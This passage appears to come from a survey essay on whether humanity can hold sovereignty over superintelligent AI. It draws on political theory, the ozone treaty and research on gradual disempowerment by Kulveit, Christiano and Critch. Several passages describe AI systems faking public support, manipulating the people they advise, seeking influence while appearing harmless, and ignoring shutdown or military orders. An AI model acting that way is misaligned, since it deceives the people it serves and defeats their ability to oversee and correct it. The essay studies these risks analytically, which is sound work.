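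### Referendums and who may call them

Tuck takes his title from the comparison with sleep. He argues that Bodin, in 1566, was the first to insist on separating sovereignty from government, and that most states now apply the distinction in their constitutions. An elected assembly passes ordinary laws, and a procedure such as a referendum ratifies the fundamental ones. In Massachusetts, an early example, voters rejected a draft constitution in 1778 and accepted another in 1780, which is still in force with many amendments.

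Some sleeping sovereigns can wake themselves. In Switzerland, the government must hold a vote on almost any constitutional change if 100,000 citizens sign a petition for it within 18 months. Britain holds a national referendum only if Parliament passes a law for one, which resembles Hobbes's fourth arrangement.

The legal theorist Martin Loughlin reviewed Tuck's book for the London Review of Books in 2016, shortly before Britain voted on leaving the European Union. He did not think the vote would be a case of the sovereign people waking up, because the government had chosen when to hold it and was using it to manage a split in its own party.

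Loughlin also raised a difficulty for Tuck, who says that the dormant sovereign has "an institutional shape". If so, somebody must have established the institution before the sovereign could act through it. Loughlin himself wrote in the London Review of Books that sovereignty "has no specific locus". He uses the word to mean the absolute authority of the political relations between a people and its governing institutions. A federal state, for instance, can be sovereign even though none of its legislatures has unlimited power.

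Loughlin's account comes closer to sovereignty without a holder, but it treats sovereignty as a relation between a people and its governing institutions, so it still requires those institutions. It fits a country whose courts, elections and legislature work, and it is hard to apply to humanity, which has no common government.

### Sieyès and the power to make a constitution

The French priest Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès argued that the nation sets up the first institution. In *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet of January 1789, he separated constituent power, the power to make a constitution, from the constituted powers that a constitution creates, such as a legislature. In his view, the nation has the constituent power and need not obey the constitution as a legislature must, because the nation existed first. He thought a nation could change its constitution whenever it wanted and that any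 way of expressing its will was good enough.

Five months later, about 600 elected commoners were at Versailles for the Estates General, an assembly the king had summoned, and were arguing with the deputies of the nobility and clergy over how it should vote. On 17 June, at Sieyès's urging, the commoners declared themselves the National Assembly. Three days later they found their hall locked, so they moved to an indoor tennis court and swore to keep meeting, wherever they had to, until France had a constitution.

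Hobbes would have said that they had no standing to meet against the king's wishes and without a publicly known place. They succeeded anyway, so a people can sometimes act in ways no law has provided for. But voters had already elected them, the king himself had brought them together, and he could not fully rely on his soldiers to disperse them.

Sieyès also wanted the nation to elect special representatives whenever it needed a new constitution. His nation can exist without an institution of its own while it is only the source of everyone else's authority, but it needs one, perhaps hastily improvised, to decide anything.

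If any expression of the nation's will is good enough, people have no rule for rejecting a false one. In November 1799 Sieyès helped Napoleon Bonaparte overthrow the government. The new constitution took effect in December, before officials had finished counting the referendum votes on it. They then announced about three million votes in favour, roughly double the real number, and 1,562 against. A superintelligent system could probably fake public support much more convincingly, which is a reason to want a strict procedure that many people can check.

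### Lefort's empty place

The French philosopher Claude Lefort argued that a democracy needs procedures to stop anyone from becoming sovereign. In essays such as *The Question of Democracy* (1983), he called power in a democracy an "empty place". Before the French Revolution, the king's body stood for the unity of the realm. Democracy removed the king and put nobody in his place. Officials use power for a limited time after winning a contest under known rules, and none of them may claim to own it or to embody the people.

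Even an election does not fill the place of power. Lefort observed that voting turns the people into a count of separate individuals just when they might be expected to speak as one. He thought totalitarian parties tried to undo this by claiming to be the people, so that anyone who opposed the party became the people's enemy.

A superintelligent system that governed indefinitely would fill the empty place of power even if it governed well. Lefort also thought that democracy separates power from knowledge, so that nobody can end a political argument by claiming to know the truth about society. A superintelligent system could make that claim more plausibly than any party has, and people might stop arguing with it.

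Lefort's place of power is empty only in the sense that nobody has a permanent right to it. A president still has an office, a staff and a term that ends on a known date. Elections, courts and a free press keep presidents from staying past that date, and without them the first person strong enough to take power would keep it.

### Control without anyone in charge

Chin and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt to explain human control without placing authority in any institution. They study whether people can get what they want, and set aside the question of who has a right to decide. They define control as setting and reaching goals, provided that the goals are realistic, success does not depend on luck, and the outcome is not "a foregone conclusion".

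Someone who wins the lottery did not control the outcome, because nobody can reliably win without cheating. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. For the same reason, if a benevolent superintelligent system kept everyone fed and healthy regardless of what they did, people would have what they wanted but would not be in control of it.

Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity, which sets the goals, from the system, which the entity uses to achieve them. When the United States decided to put a man on the moon, the government was the entity and the Apollo programme was the system. The two overlapped, since the programme's workforce of up to 400,000 included parts of the government.

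An entity does not need a leader. Nobody directs the world's mathematicians, but an observer can infer from their behaviour that the field as a whole has the goal of discovering mathematical truths. An AI system can also be an entity if it acts as though it has goals of its own.

To be in control, an entity must meet four requirements:

1. It can set goals and change them. A government that cannot convene, or cannot find a majority for any bill, fails this requirement although it still exists.
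2. Its system has a working control loop, in which it senses the situation, decides what to do, intervenes and then checks the result. Inspectors who received a data centre's records a month late would break the loop at the first step.
3. Its system has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that copes with ordinary winters may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is too slow for any weather. Capacity that nobody would actually use does not count.
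4. The parts of the system have sub-goals that serve the main goal. If a driver steals a lorry full of parcels, he is in control of the lorry but his company has lost control of its deliveries.

The last two requirements can conflict. For example, strict instructions stop a driver from working against the company, but they may also stop him from finding another route when the road is closed.

Control is always over a particular goal. Chin and colleagues define an entity as in control of a goal if it has at least one system available that can reliably achieve it. Humanity could therefore be in control of its food supply but have no reliable way to stop a certain AI system. They give the example of the *Titanic*, which would have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments but sank with five. They think people should prepare to recover from partial losses of control, since nobody can prevent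 them all.

They write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority". In their account, nobody has laid down what humanity is trying to achieve or planned how it should notice and correct its mistakes. What it aims for takes shape as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. They see this as an advantage because many separate peoples and institutions are unlikely to fail for the same reason at the same time. They worry that AI is eroding this advantage, and cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for large language models that businesses build into their own software.

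### Can humanity set a goal?

Humanity has trouble with the first requirement. If a government that cannot convene has lost the ability to set goals, it is hard to see how humanity, which has never convened, could have it. Chin and colleagues can reply that humanity's goals, like those of mathematicians, show in its behaviour. (Whether such a loose collection of people can count as an agent is a further question, about group agency.)

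If observers infer humanity's goal from its behaviour, they can conclude that it wanted almost anything it brought about. Carbon dioxide emissions, for example, have risen through most of the past century. Humanity could be in control if its goal is cheap energy, but not if its goal is a stable climate. To tell which goal it has, we would need evidence other than the result, such as a vote, a treaty or at least a consistent pattern in what people say they want.

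Mathematics is also an unusually easy case. A mathematician who proves nothing does not undo anyone else's proof, so the field can succeed without power over its members. But a single developer can cause a ban on dangerous AI systems to fail.

Chin and colleagues turn to institutions when they consider how humanity could set goals deliberately. They say that the United Nations acted on humanity's behalf when it set its development goals, and that much of the world agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They suggest that the slowness of such bodies may be useful because it gives people time to see whether a new goal benefits them. That makes sense for deciding whether to build superintelligence, but a body that slow would fail their third requirement, as the yearly thermostat does, if it had to stop a system that could cause a catastrophe within hours.

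### How the ozone layer recovered

Chin and colleagues give one example of a working control loop for all of humanity, the repair of the ozone layer. The layer shields life from ultraviolet light, and it was being thinned by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In their brief account, humanity sensed the damage, decided collectively to ban CFCs, and intervened by carrying out the ban.

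The first response to CFCs came without a world institution. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained them, some manufacturers dropped CFCs, and the United States and a few other countries then banned most uses in spray cans. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years. This is good evidence that scattered people and governments can pursue a common aim with nobody in charge. But their efforts were not enough, because by the mid-1980s production was rising again as manufacturers found more buyers for other uses.

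In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The members meet every year and have since turned the cuts into a complete phase-out. They have always reached consensus, but if they cannot, two thirds of those voting can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it.

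The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Since 1991 a fund has paid more than $4 billion for developing countries to switch to substitutes. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the fund. Every country has now joined the treaty.

The control loop worked again in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and emissions fell back within a few years. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

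So humanity did make this decision through an institution, a yearly meeting with a membership list and a voting rule. Humanity had no permanent ruler, and the meeting had authority only over a list of chemicals. Countries could also leave the treaty, so it did not become sovereign over them. The ozone case supports the claim that humanity can govern a dangerous technology without a world government, but not the stronger claim that it can do so without any institution.

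Violations were also less dangerous than they might be with superintelligence. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas that everyone releases over decades, so the factories in China slowed the recovery without preventing it. With superintelligence, a single violation might cause a catastrophe, and people might not have several years to find it.

### Could humanity call itself together?

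The United Nations already has a way for the world's governments to meet at short notice. Under a 1950 resolution, the General Assembly can hold an emergency session within 24 hours of a request from a majority of UN members or any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members. No permanent member can veto the request. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Security Council resolutions on the fighting in Egypt, where they were about to intervene. The Assembly met within days and called for a ceasefire.

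Governments can meet this way without a ruler's permission, which is one part of what Hobbes's test requires of a people. But the delegates speak for governments, some of which do not let their people vote freely, and the Assembly can only recommend measures such as a ceasefire. Britain and France stopped fighting within a week, mainly because the United States refused to help support the falling pound.

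A treaty on superintelligence could combine the two arrangements. Its members could meet on fixed dates, or sooner if enough of them asked, and could pass binding decisions by a two-thirds vote, as the members of the Montreal Protocol can. They would also need to authorize someone to stop a system between meetings, and to keep the power to dismiss that person. Communications, voting and vote counting would have to work without help from any AI system whose future was in question.

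## The case that authority held by nobody is control already lost

People can't dismiss an official for a decision unless they know who made it. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that modern bureaucracy was making this impossible to know. Some AI researchers expect AI to make the problem much worse, until people still vote and own property but can no longer change what their governments and economies do. If they are right, and humanity has no institution to exercise the sovereignty it claims over AI, it may lose control while still claiming to be sovereign.

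### Rule by nobody

Ancient Greek writers sorted governments by whether one person, a few or many ruled. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) adds bureaucracy. She calls it "rule by Nobody" because decisions come out of an intricate system of offices, and nobody can hold any one person or group responsible for them. She reasons that if a tyranny is a government that does not have to account for itself, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical kind, "since there is no one left who could even be asked to answer".

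Suppose a man's disability benefit stops. The clerk tells him that the software made the decision. The supplier says that its software applies the ministry's criteria, the ministry took the criteria from a consultant's model, and the minister does not comment on individual cases. All of them may be telling the truth. In another passage of her New York Review of Books essay, Arendt writes that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves people with nobody to argue with, bring grievances to or put pressure on.

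In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt warned that rule by nobody "is not necessarily no-rule". Shared expectations and administrative routine can make people conform even if no ruler gives orders. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022), she first wrote about colonial officials who governed India, Egypt and Algeria outside the law, and only later worried that trained administrators would replace self-government in democracies.

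Arendt's argument is about accountability, and it needs a further step to apply to control. People can change what happens without finding anyone to blame, as American shoppers did when they stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs. But the shoppers had an effect because manufacturers needed customers, whereas the man who lost his benefit has nothing that the ministry needs.

Arendt thought that every government needs the cooperation of many people. Even a totalitarian ruler depends on secret police and informers, and weapons are useless once soldiers stop obeying. In March 1920, for instance, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers went on a general strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up within five days.

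She allowed for one exception, writing that robot soldiers might let one man with a button destroy anyone he pleased. Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment extend that exception to machines that replace anyone else whose work a government or company needs, including the kind of workers and officials who defeated Kapp.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. All three also need people to run them, so they have to keep enough people alive, skilled and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than the deliberate steering, and think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

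Companies pay people to work, and people spend their pay on what companies make. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. As long as people earn and spend most of the money, companies mostly have to make things people want.

A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and willing conscripts has reason to build schools and extend the vote.

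They treat a culture as a collection of ideas and habits that compete to spread. Ideologies have done enormous harm, but until now every ideology has needed living followers, so one that ruined all the communities that adopted it would tend to disappear with them.

AI could remove these needs one at a time. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people to do others, but AI may become better than people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that automation creates. A company that keeps people in every decision would then lose business to a faster one that lets AI decide. A government would automate because it feared falling behind its rivals, and lonely people might prefer AI companions with limitless patience. All this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asked.

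Each system could then drift. Companies could sell more and more to other automated companies, and governments could attend mainly to whoever supplied their revenue. Ideas could spread because AI systems copy them easily, whether or not the ideas do people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of this. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and their writing became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave much the same way. Sydney did little harm, and the case shows only that machines can help keep a cultural pattern going.

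The drift could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are today but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, automated companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can no longer afford necessities. Barrett and colleagues report that some writers count loss of control as a harm in itself. Someone who cares only about living standards might accept relative disempowerment, but would have to trust that it would not become absolute, because people would by then have little power to prevent that.

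### A state that no longer needs wages

Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, and 200 a year after some decades of automation. These figures are invented to illustrate how the government's interests would change.

| Source of revenue | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 50 | 5 |
| Taxes on household spending | 25 | 15 |
| Taxes on company profits | 25 | 180 |

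A general strike that stopped all wages would directly cost the government half its revenue before automation, but 2.5% afterwards. If the automated companies moved abroad, it could lose 90%. The government is richer than before and has good reason to listen to the companies first.

As wages fall, ministers use taxes on profits to pay everyone a basic income. This is a sensible policy that might prevent a lot of poverty. But people who used to fund the state now depend on it, and the government can threaten to cut their income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People have lost most of their influence over the economy, so they rely on their influence over the state, but the state has also become less dependent on them.

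The ministers then spend less on universities, because few graduates find work, and more on power stations for data centres. They automate the tax office and much of the police, since AI systems cost less and do not take bribes. Nobody designs these reforms to weaken the public, but a coup leader like Kapp would now have machines to run the railways, staff the ministries and keep order.

The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising. They also run the AI systems that give people most of their news and advice, so they can influence what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence the law and public attitudes with only human lobbyists and advertisers.

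Eventually voters elect a party that promises to limit automation. Its ministers need AI systems to draft the law, because no official can understand the tax code any longer. The companies say they will leave, a neighbouring country offers them lower taxes, and the treasury calculates that the basic income would have to fall by half. The party orders a review instead. Nobody has openly defied the voters, and everyone they might blame can point to a constraint that someone else imposed.

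If engineers then warned that one of the companies' systems was dangerous and had to be shut down that night, the regulator might still have the legal power to do it and a working off switch. But using it could cut off most of the state's revenue and most households' only income.

### How good is the evidence?

The nearest real cases are rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income and need less tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on the public. Political scientists who have tested this disagree with one another. In a 2001 study of more than a hundred countries, Michael Ross found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian.

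Norway became a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But its government still taxes wages heavily and needs Norwegians to run the country, so Norway's experience is weak evidence about a state that could do without its citizens.

Some people have also had little influence over a government that needed their work. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have no vote there. Workers gain influence only if they can withhold their work together, which is very difficult when the government can deport strikers. Pensioners, by contrast, do little paid work but have a good deal of political influence in many democracies. This is some evidence that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet had a whole population whose labour was not needed.

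There is good historical evidence that people have some influence over a state that depends on them. The claim that they would lose nearly all of it without that dependence rests mostly on argument, because nobody has observed a modern state that could do without human workers, officials and soldiers all at once.

### Christiano and Critch

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early description of a slow loss of control. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can use trial and error to find out which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society he wants.

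Society could therefore become much better at meeting its targets while achieving less of what they were meant to achieve. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. For a while people could fix such problems by choosing better targets. Once the system became too complex for them to understand, they would need AI to choose the targets too, and would have to judge its choices by another measure.

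Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would perform well in training as a way to gain it. They would stay useful and apparently harmless until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. In a quieter version, military leaders who still have authority over their automated forces issue an order and find that the forces ignore it.

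Two years later the AI researcher Andrew Critch moved the emphasis from individual systems to the processes they take part in. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", and gives wars and economies as obvious examples. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers, and the economy goes on automating.

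In his best-known story, about a production web, companies automate their management to work faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. In time they supply one another with everything they need, from materials to electricity, and nothing they buy or sell gives them a reason to protect people. They might then use up or pollute resources that people need but machines don't.

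There is a good objection to the claim that competition must push human interests out of every company. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals, and could join the web while still spending its profits as the shareholders wished. The objection is weaker for shared resources such as air and water, because companies that each serve their own shareholders well can together ruin something everybody needs. Governments would have to prevent that, and people with no shares would depend on governments entirely.

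In 2024 Critch estimated about a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that risk in the 2030s. The estimate was his personal judgement, and the production web is a story about how this could happen, so neither should count as evidence that it will.

Kulveit and colleagues added that institutions had served people until now because they depended on human participation. Christiano's scenario requires targets that diverge from what people want, and the production web requires a self-sufficient group of companies. The newer account requires only that people stop being necessary. The economy, the state and culture then each weaken the means of correcting the others.

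Other researchers have since tried to make the scenario usable in risk management. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a path from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people who cannot afford to survive. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Those measures would help against absolute disempowerment, but if the state paid for them, they would leave people as dependent on it as the basic income did. Safety engineers have made less progress. Barrett and colleagues model a controller that acts on a process, and they leave systems with no single controller for future work.

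### Could loyal AI delegates speak for people?

If people lose influence because AI is faster and more capable, one remedy is to give each person an AI, so that they can take part in decisions without slowing them down. Kulveit and colleagues suggest delegates that would advocate for people's interests and keep up with the competition. A delegate could read a 4,000-page bill overnight, warn its owner about manipulative advertising and negotiate with millions of other delegates to find a policy that most of their owners would accept.

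This reply is the most promising because it uses the same technology that causes the problem, but it depends on technical progress that nobody can guarantee. Owners would need a way to tell a loyal delegate from one that only made them feel well represented, which is the same problem Christiano raises about advisers.

Even a perfectly loyal delegate can bargain only with what its owner has. If nobody needed the owner's work, money or vote, an excellent delegate could do little for them, just as an excellent lawyer can do little for a client with no legal claim. A delegate could do much more for people who kept substantial property or secure political rights.

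Property might not give people influence for long, though. Suppose that people's delegates and a group of fully automated companies start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year. The companies reinvest everything, while the delegates spend part of their earnings on their owners, so the delegates' wealth grows at 15%. After 50 years the delegates would have more than 1,000 times their original wealth but only about 11% of the total. Their owners would be rich, but the companies could outspend the delegates eight to one in any contest decided by spending. Kulveit and colleagues cite a parallel from Beren Millidge, who notes that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

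The calculation assumes that the companies have no owners who want to spend the profits. If people own the companies and can still enforce their rights, the gap need not open. Delegates could also help their owners agree on taxes that would close it. But even loyal delegates might not agree on such taxes, because the citizens of each country might tell theirs to keep the country ahead of its rivals, and the race would then continue even with better negotiators.

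### Did humanity ever have control to lose?

Nobody has ever been in charge of humanity. No one decided to have an industrial revolution, and no government planned the spread of English or the growth of cities. People have managed without central control for thousands of years, so it seems odd to say that AI could take such control from them.

The absence of an identifiable authority does not prove that control is lost, so one version of the argument fails. No identifiable authority runs the world economy, and none did when people abolished child labour in many countries and phased out CFCs. Arendt's "rule by nobody" also depended on human clerks and policemen, who could refuse to carry on.

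But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have had many separate kinds of leverage and could lose them one after another. They do not claim that humanity ever had a central authority. Even in an economy that nobody directs, people have leverage while it needs them as workers and customers, and they would lose that leverage if it stopped needing them.

Something like this happened to the tenants of the Scottish Highlands. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, clan chiefs wanted many tenants partly because tenants could fight for them. After the failed Jacobite rising of 1745, the British government broke the chiefs' military power, and many landlords later found that sheep brought in more money than people did. Over the following century they evicted tens of thousands of tenants. Neither the chiefs nor the tenants had ever controlled the wider economy, but the tenants had lost the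 military value that used to protect them.

In the 1880s the remaining small tenants, known as crofters, refused to pay rent and occupied land. Many of them had just gained the vote, and in 1886 Parliament gave them security of tenure. They recovered some protection because they had political leverage, even though the landlords still had little need for them. Tenants evicted earlier could at least look for work in Glasgow or Canada, but if AI made people unnecessary everywhere, they would have nowhere similar to go.

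"Humanity" also includes people with very unequal influence. Slaves, colonised peoples and, for most of history, nearly all women had little say in how their societies worked. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies that depended on people still produced abhorrent results. They claim only that this dependence gave people some influence and limited how bad societies could get, because a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. That limit was too weak to prevent slavery or genocide, so losing it would matter most if other protections failed too.

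### Could people notice the drift and reverse it?

A slow process gives people time to react. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) classes gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control rather than an adversarial one, in which an AI works against its overseers. He argues that accidental cases need circuit-breakers, automatic interventions that people set up in advance, modeled on trading halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. He reasons that an adversary adapts to each countermeasure, while an accidental process stops when something breaks the links that drive it.

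Circuit-breakers have worked in finance. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one heavily traded futures contract stopped its fall, and prices soon began to recover. The pause worked because the exchange could measure the problem exactly and traders could resume trading a moment later.

Christiano expects that gradual disempowerment may never reach a point where people agree that things have gone wrong, since they would be getting richer for a while and experts would disagree about whether the changes were good. Early signs could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. People would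 have the most leverage while their wages were still rising, when they had little reason to complain.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that might give earlier warning, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. A government could use such a measure to trigger restrictions, for example by requiring a licence for further automation whenever wages fell below 45% of output. But companies could then keep wages above that threshold by paying people for jobs with no real influence, while human influence continued to decline.

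People have noticed and reversed failures of this kind before, though sometimes very slowly. From 1999 British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. Managers, the software's supplier and ministers relied on one another's assurances for years. Campaigners and journalists kept investigating, a High Court judge found in 2019 that the system had serious faults, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. They could expose and correct the failure because they did not depend on Horizon for evidence, income or work.

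Taking back control also becomes harder and more dangerous as people depend more on AI. Gruetzemacher's own description of gradual disempowerment includes people who have lost survival skills or cannot collectively decide to switch the systems off. He warns that shutting down power infrastructure could directly affect life support for billions of people, and he recommends securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity beforehand. Like a strike fund, these supplies would make a threat to turn AI off credible, because people could live without it for a few months.

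The drift might also stop by itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed people for even a tenth of essential work, those people could strike, as the workers of Berlin did. How long AI will need such help is a question for forecasters rather than for theories of sovereignty.

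If AI progress continues, a single country that slowed automation to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to work only if many countries adopt them together. Governments would have to agree on those limits while they still needed their citizens enough to want the limits.

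## Whether sovereignty without an institutional holder is coherent

Chin and colleagues think humanity can have goals even though nobody leads it. Hobbes thought a people with no fixed way to meet could neither act nor have rights. If Hobbes was right, humanity cannot have the final say over superintelligent AI until it has an institution through which to decide.

People who reject unlocated authority usually reason along these lines:

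1. Having authority means being able to make decisions that bind others.
2. Only an agent can make a decision.
3. A crowd with no organisation is not an agent.
4. Without institutions, humanity is such a crowd.
5. Authority over AI therefore belongs to an organised group or to nobody.

If this argument works, someone who opposes every world institution for AI has to accept that nobody has final authority over AI on humanity's behalf.

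### Can a people keep a right it cannot use?

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940, and the Soviet Union annexed all three that August. For most of the next half-century, no institution in those countries could make an important decision without Moscow's permission. Yet the United States never recognised the annexation, and Baltic diplomats kept missions open there. When the three countries regained independence in 1991, their governments claimed to be restoring the old states, and many other governments accepted that claim.

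A people can apparently keep its right to govern itself long after it loses the power to do so, which suggests that authority does not require a constant ability to decide. Few people would accept that the Baltic peoples had no right to govern themselves in 1980, or that the Soviet annexation had become rightful because it was thorough.

But diplomats carried on the work of the old Baltic governments, foreign ministries dealt with those diplomats, and everyone knew which states the claim to sovereignty referred to. If a superintelligent system took control everywhere, no foreign government would be left to recognise anyone's claim. People might still have a moral right to govern themselves, but nobody could act on it.

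The argument therefore needs a weaker first premise, that whoever has authority must have some possible way to exercise it, now or later. A people with no institution today might still meet this requirement if it could create one.

### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can be an agent. List says in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an agent must have beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on its goals in the light of its beliefs. Economists treat firms this way when they predict that a firm will raise its prices to increase its profits. List argues that if we cannot explain a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one.

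The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. List says the same of workers on strike, who cooperate but remain separate agents. His example shows that people can have a great deal of power together without forming a group agent, so the argument against unlocated authority does not apply to the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

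*Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds that a group agent needs an authorised spokesperson or a voice that its members construct, so that it can make commitments and keep them. Humanity has neither, so if someone promised a company on humanity's behalf that it could run a superintelligent system for ten years, nobody could say whether humanity had made the promise.

### Three regulators and one halt

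Organisation involves more than a membership list and regular meetings. A commission of three regulators, for example, might be required to halt an AI system if it is dangerous and halting it would be lawful, and forbidden to halt it otherwise.

| | Is the system dangerous? | Would a halt be lawful? | Should the commission halt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator B | Yes | No | No |
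| Regulator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent with one another, even though each regulator's own views are consistent. Two of the three think the system is dangerous and two think a halt would be lawful, yet only A votes to halt. If the commission adopted every majority view, it would accept that it was obliged to stop the system but decide not to.

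The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges. On each point the claimant has to prove, a majority of judges can agree with the claimant, while a different majority rejects the claim. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma. He argues that any group with a lasting purpose will face it, because its past judgments limit what it can consistently decide next.

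The regulators might not notice the problem if they took the votes months apart. In March they find by two to one that the system is dangerous. In June they publish guidance, also by two to one, that the law allows them to halt it. In September the engineers ask for a halt, and the regulators refuse by two to one. None of them has changed position, but the engineers can cite the first two decisions and the company's lawyers can cite the third.

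To avoid this, the commission could vote only on the danger and the law, and accept whatever follows, which here means a halt. It could instead vote on the halt and then withdraw an earlier finding, for example by declaring the system safe although most of its members think it dangerous. Pettit expects a credible group to let its earlier findings decide most of the time, because nobody would take seriously a group that dropped them whenever they became inconvenient. The commission could also vote on the halt and give no reasons, but a company appealing the decision would have no finding to challenge.

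The procedure also affects how often the commission makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each regulator answers each question correctly with probability 0.8, and that all the answers are independent. A majority then answers a given question correctly with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If the system is dangerous and a halt is lawful, a commission that votes on the two questions separately halts the system with probability 0.896², or about 0.80. If the regulators vote directly on the halt, each supports it with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and a majority does so with probability of about 0.70. But if the system is safe and a halt would be lawful, voting on the two questions leads to a mistaken halt about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for a direct vote.

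The regulators have no joint view on the halt until they settle on a procedure for combining their votes. They also need to settle it before they see the votes, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can choose the result. Requiring a larger majority for each finding would help. If four members of a five-member commission accept each of two findings, at least three members must accept both.

A group can even adopt a view that none of its members holds. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Each would agree if the danger were serious, the protection effective and the loss of pay bearable. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the protection works and the third cannot bear the loss, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three think each condition is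 met, so if they vote on the conditions separately and follow the results, the company buys the protection. Pettit concludes that such a group has a mind of its own, in the limited sense that it forms judgments and intentions that can differ from those of its members.

The philosopher Moen accepts that majorities can be inconsistent but challenges the conclusion that groups are agents in their own right. One difficulty is that members may vote strategically. If the commission decides by its votes on the danger and the law, B can vote that the system is safe without believing it, which removes the majority for danger and prevents the halt. To explain the result we need to know what B wanted, and saying that the commission believed the system was safe does not help.

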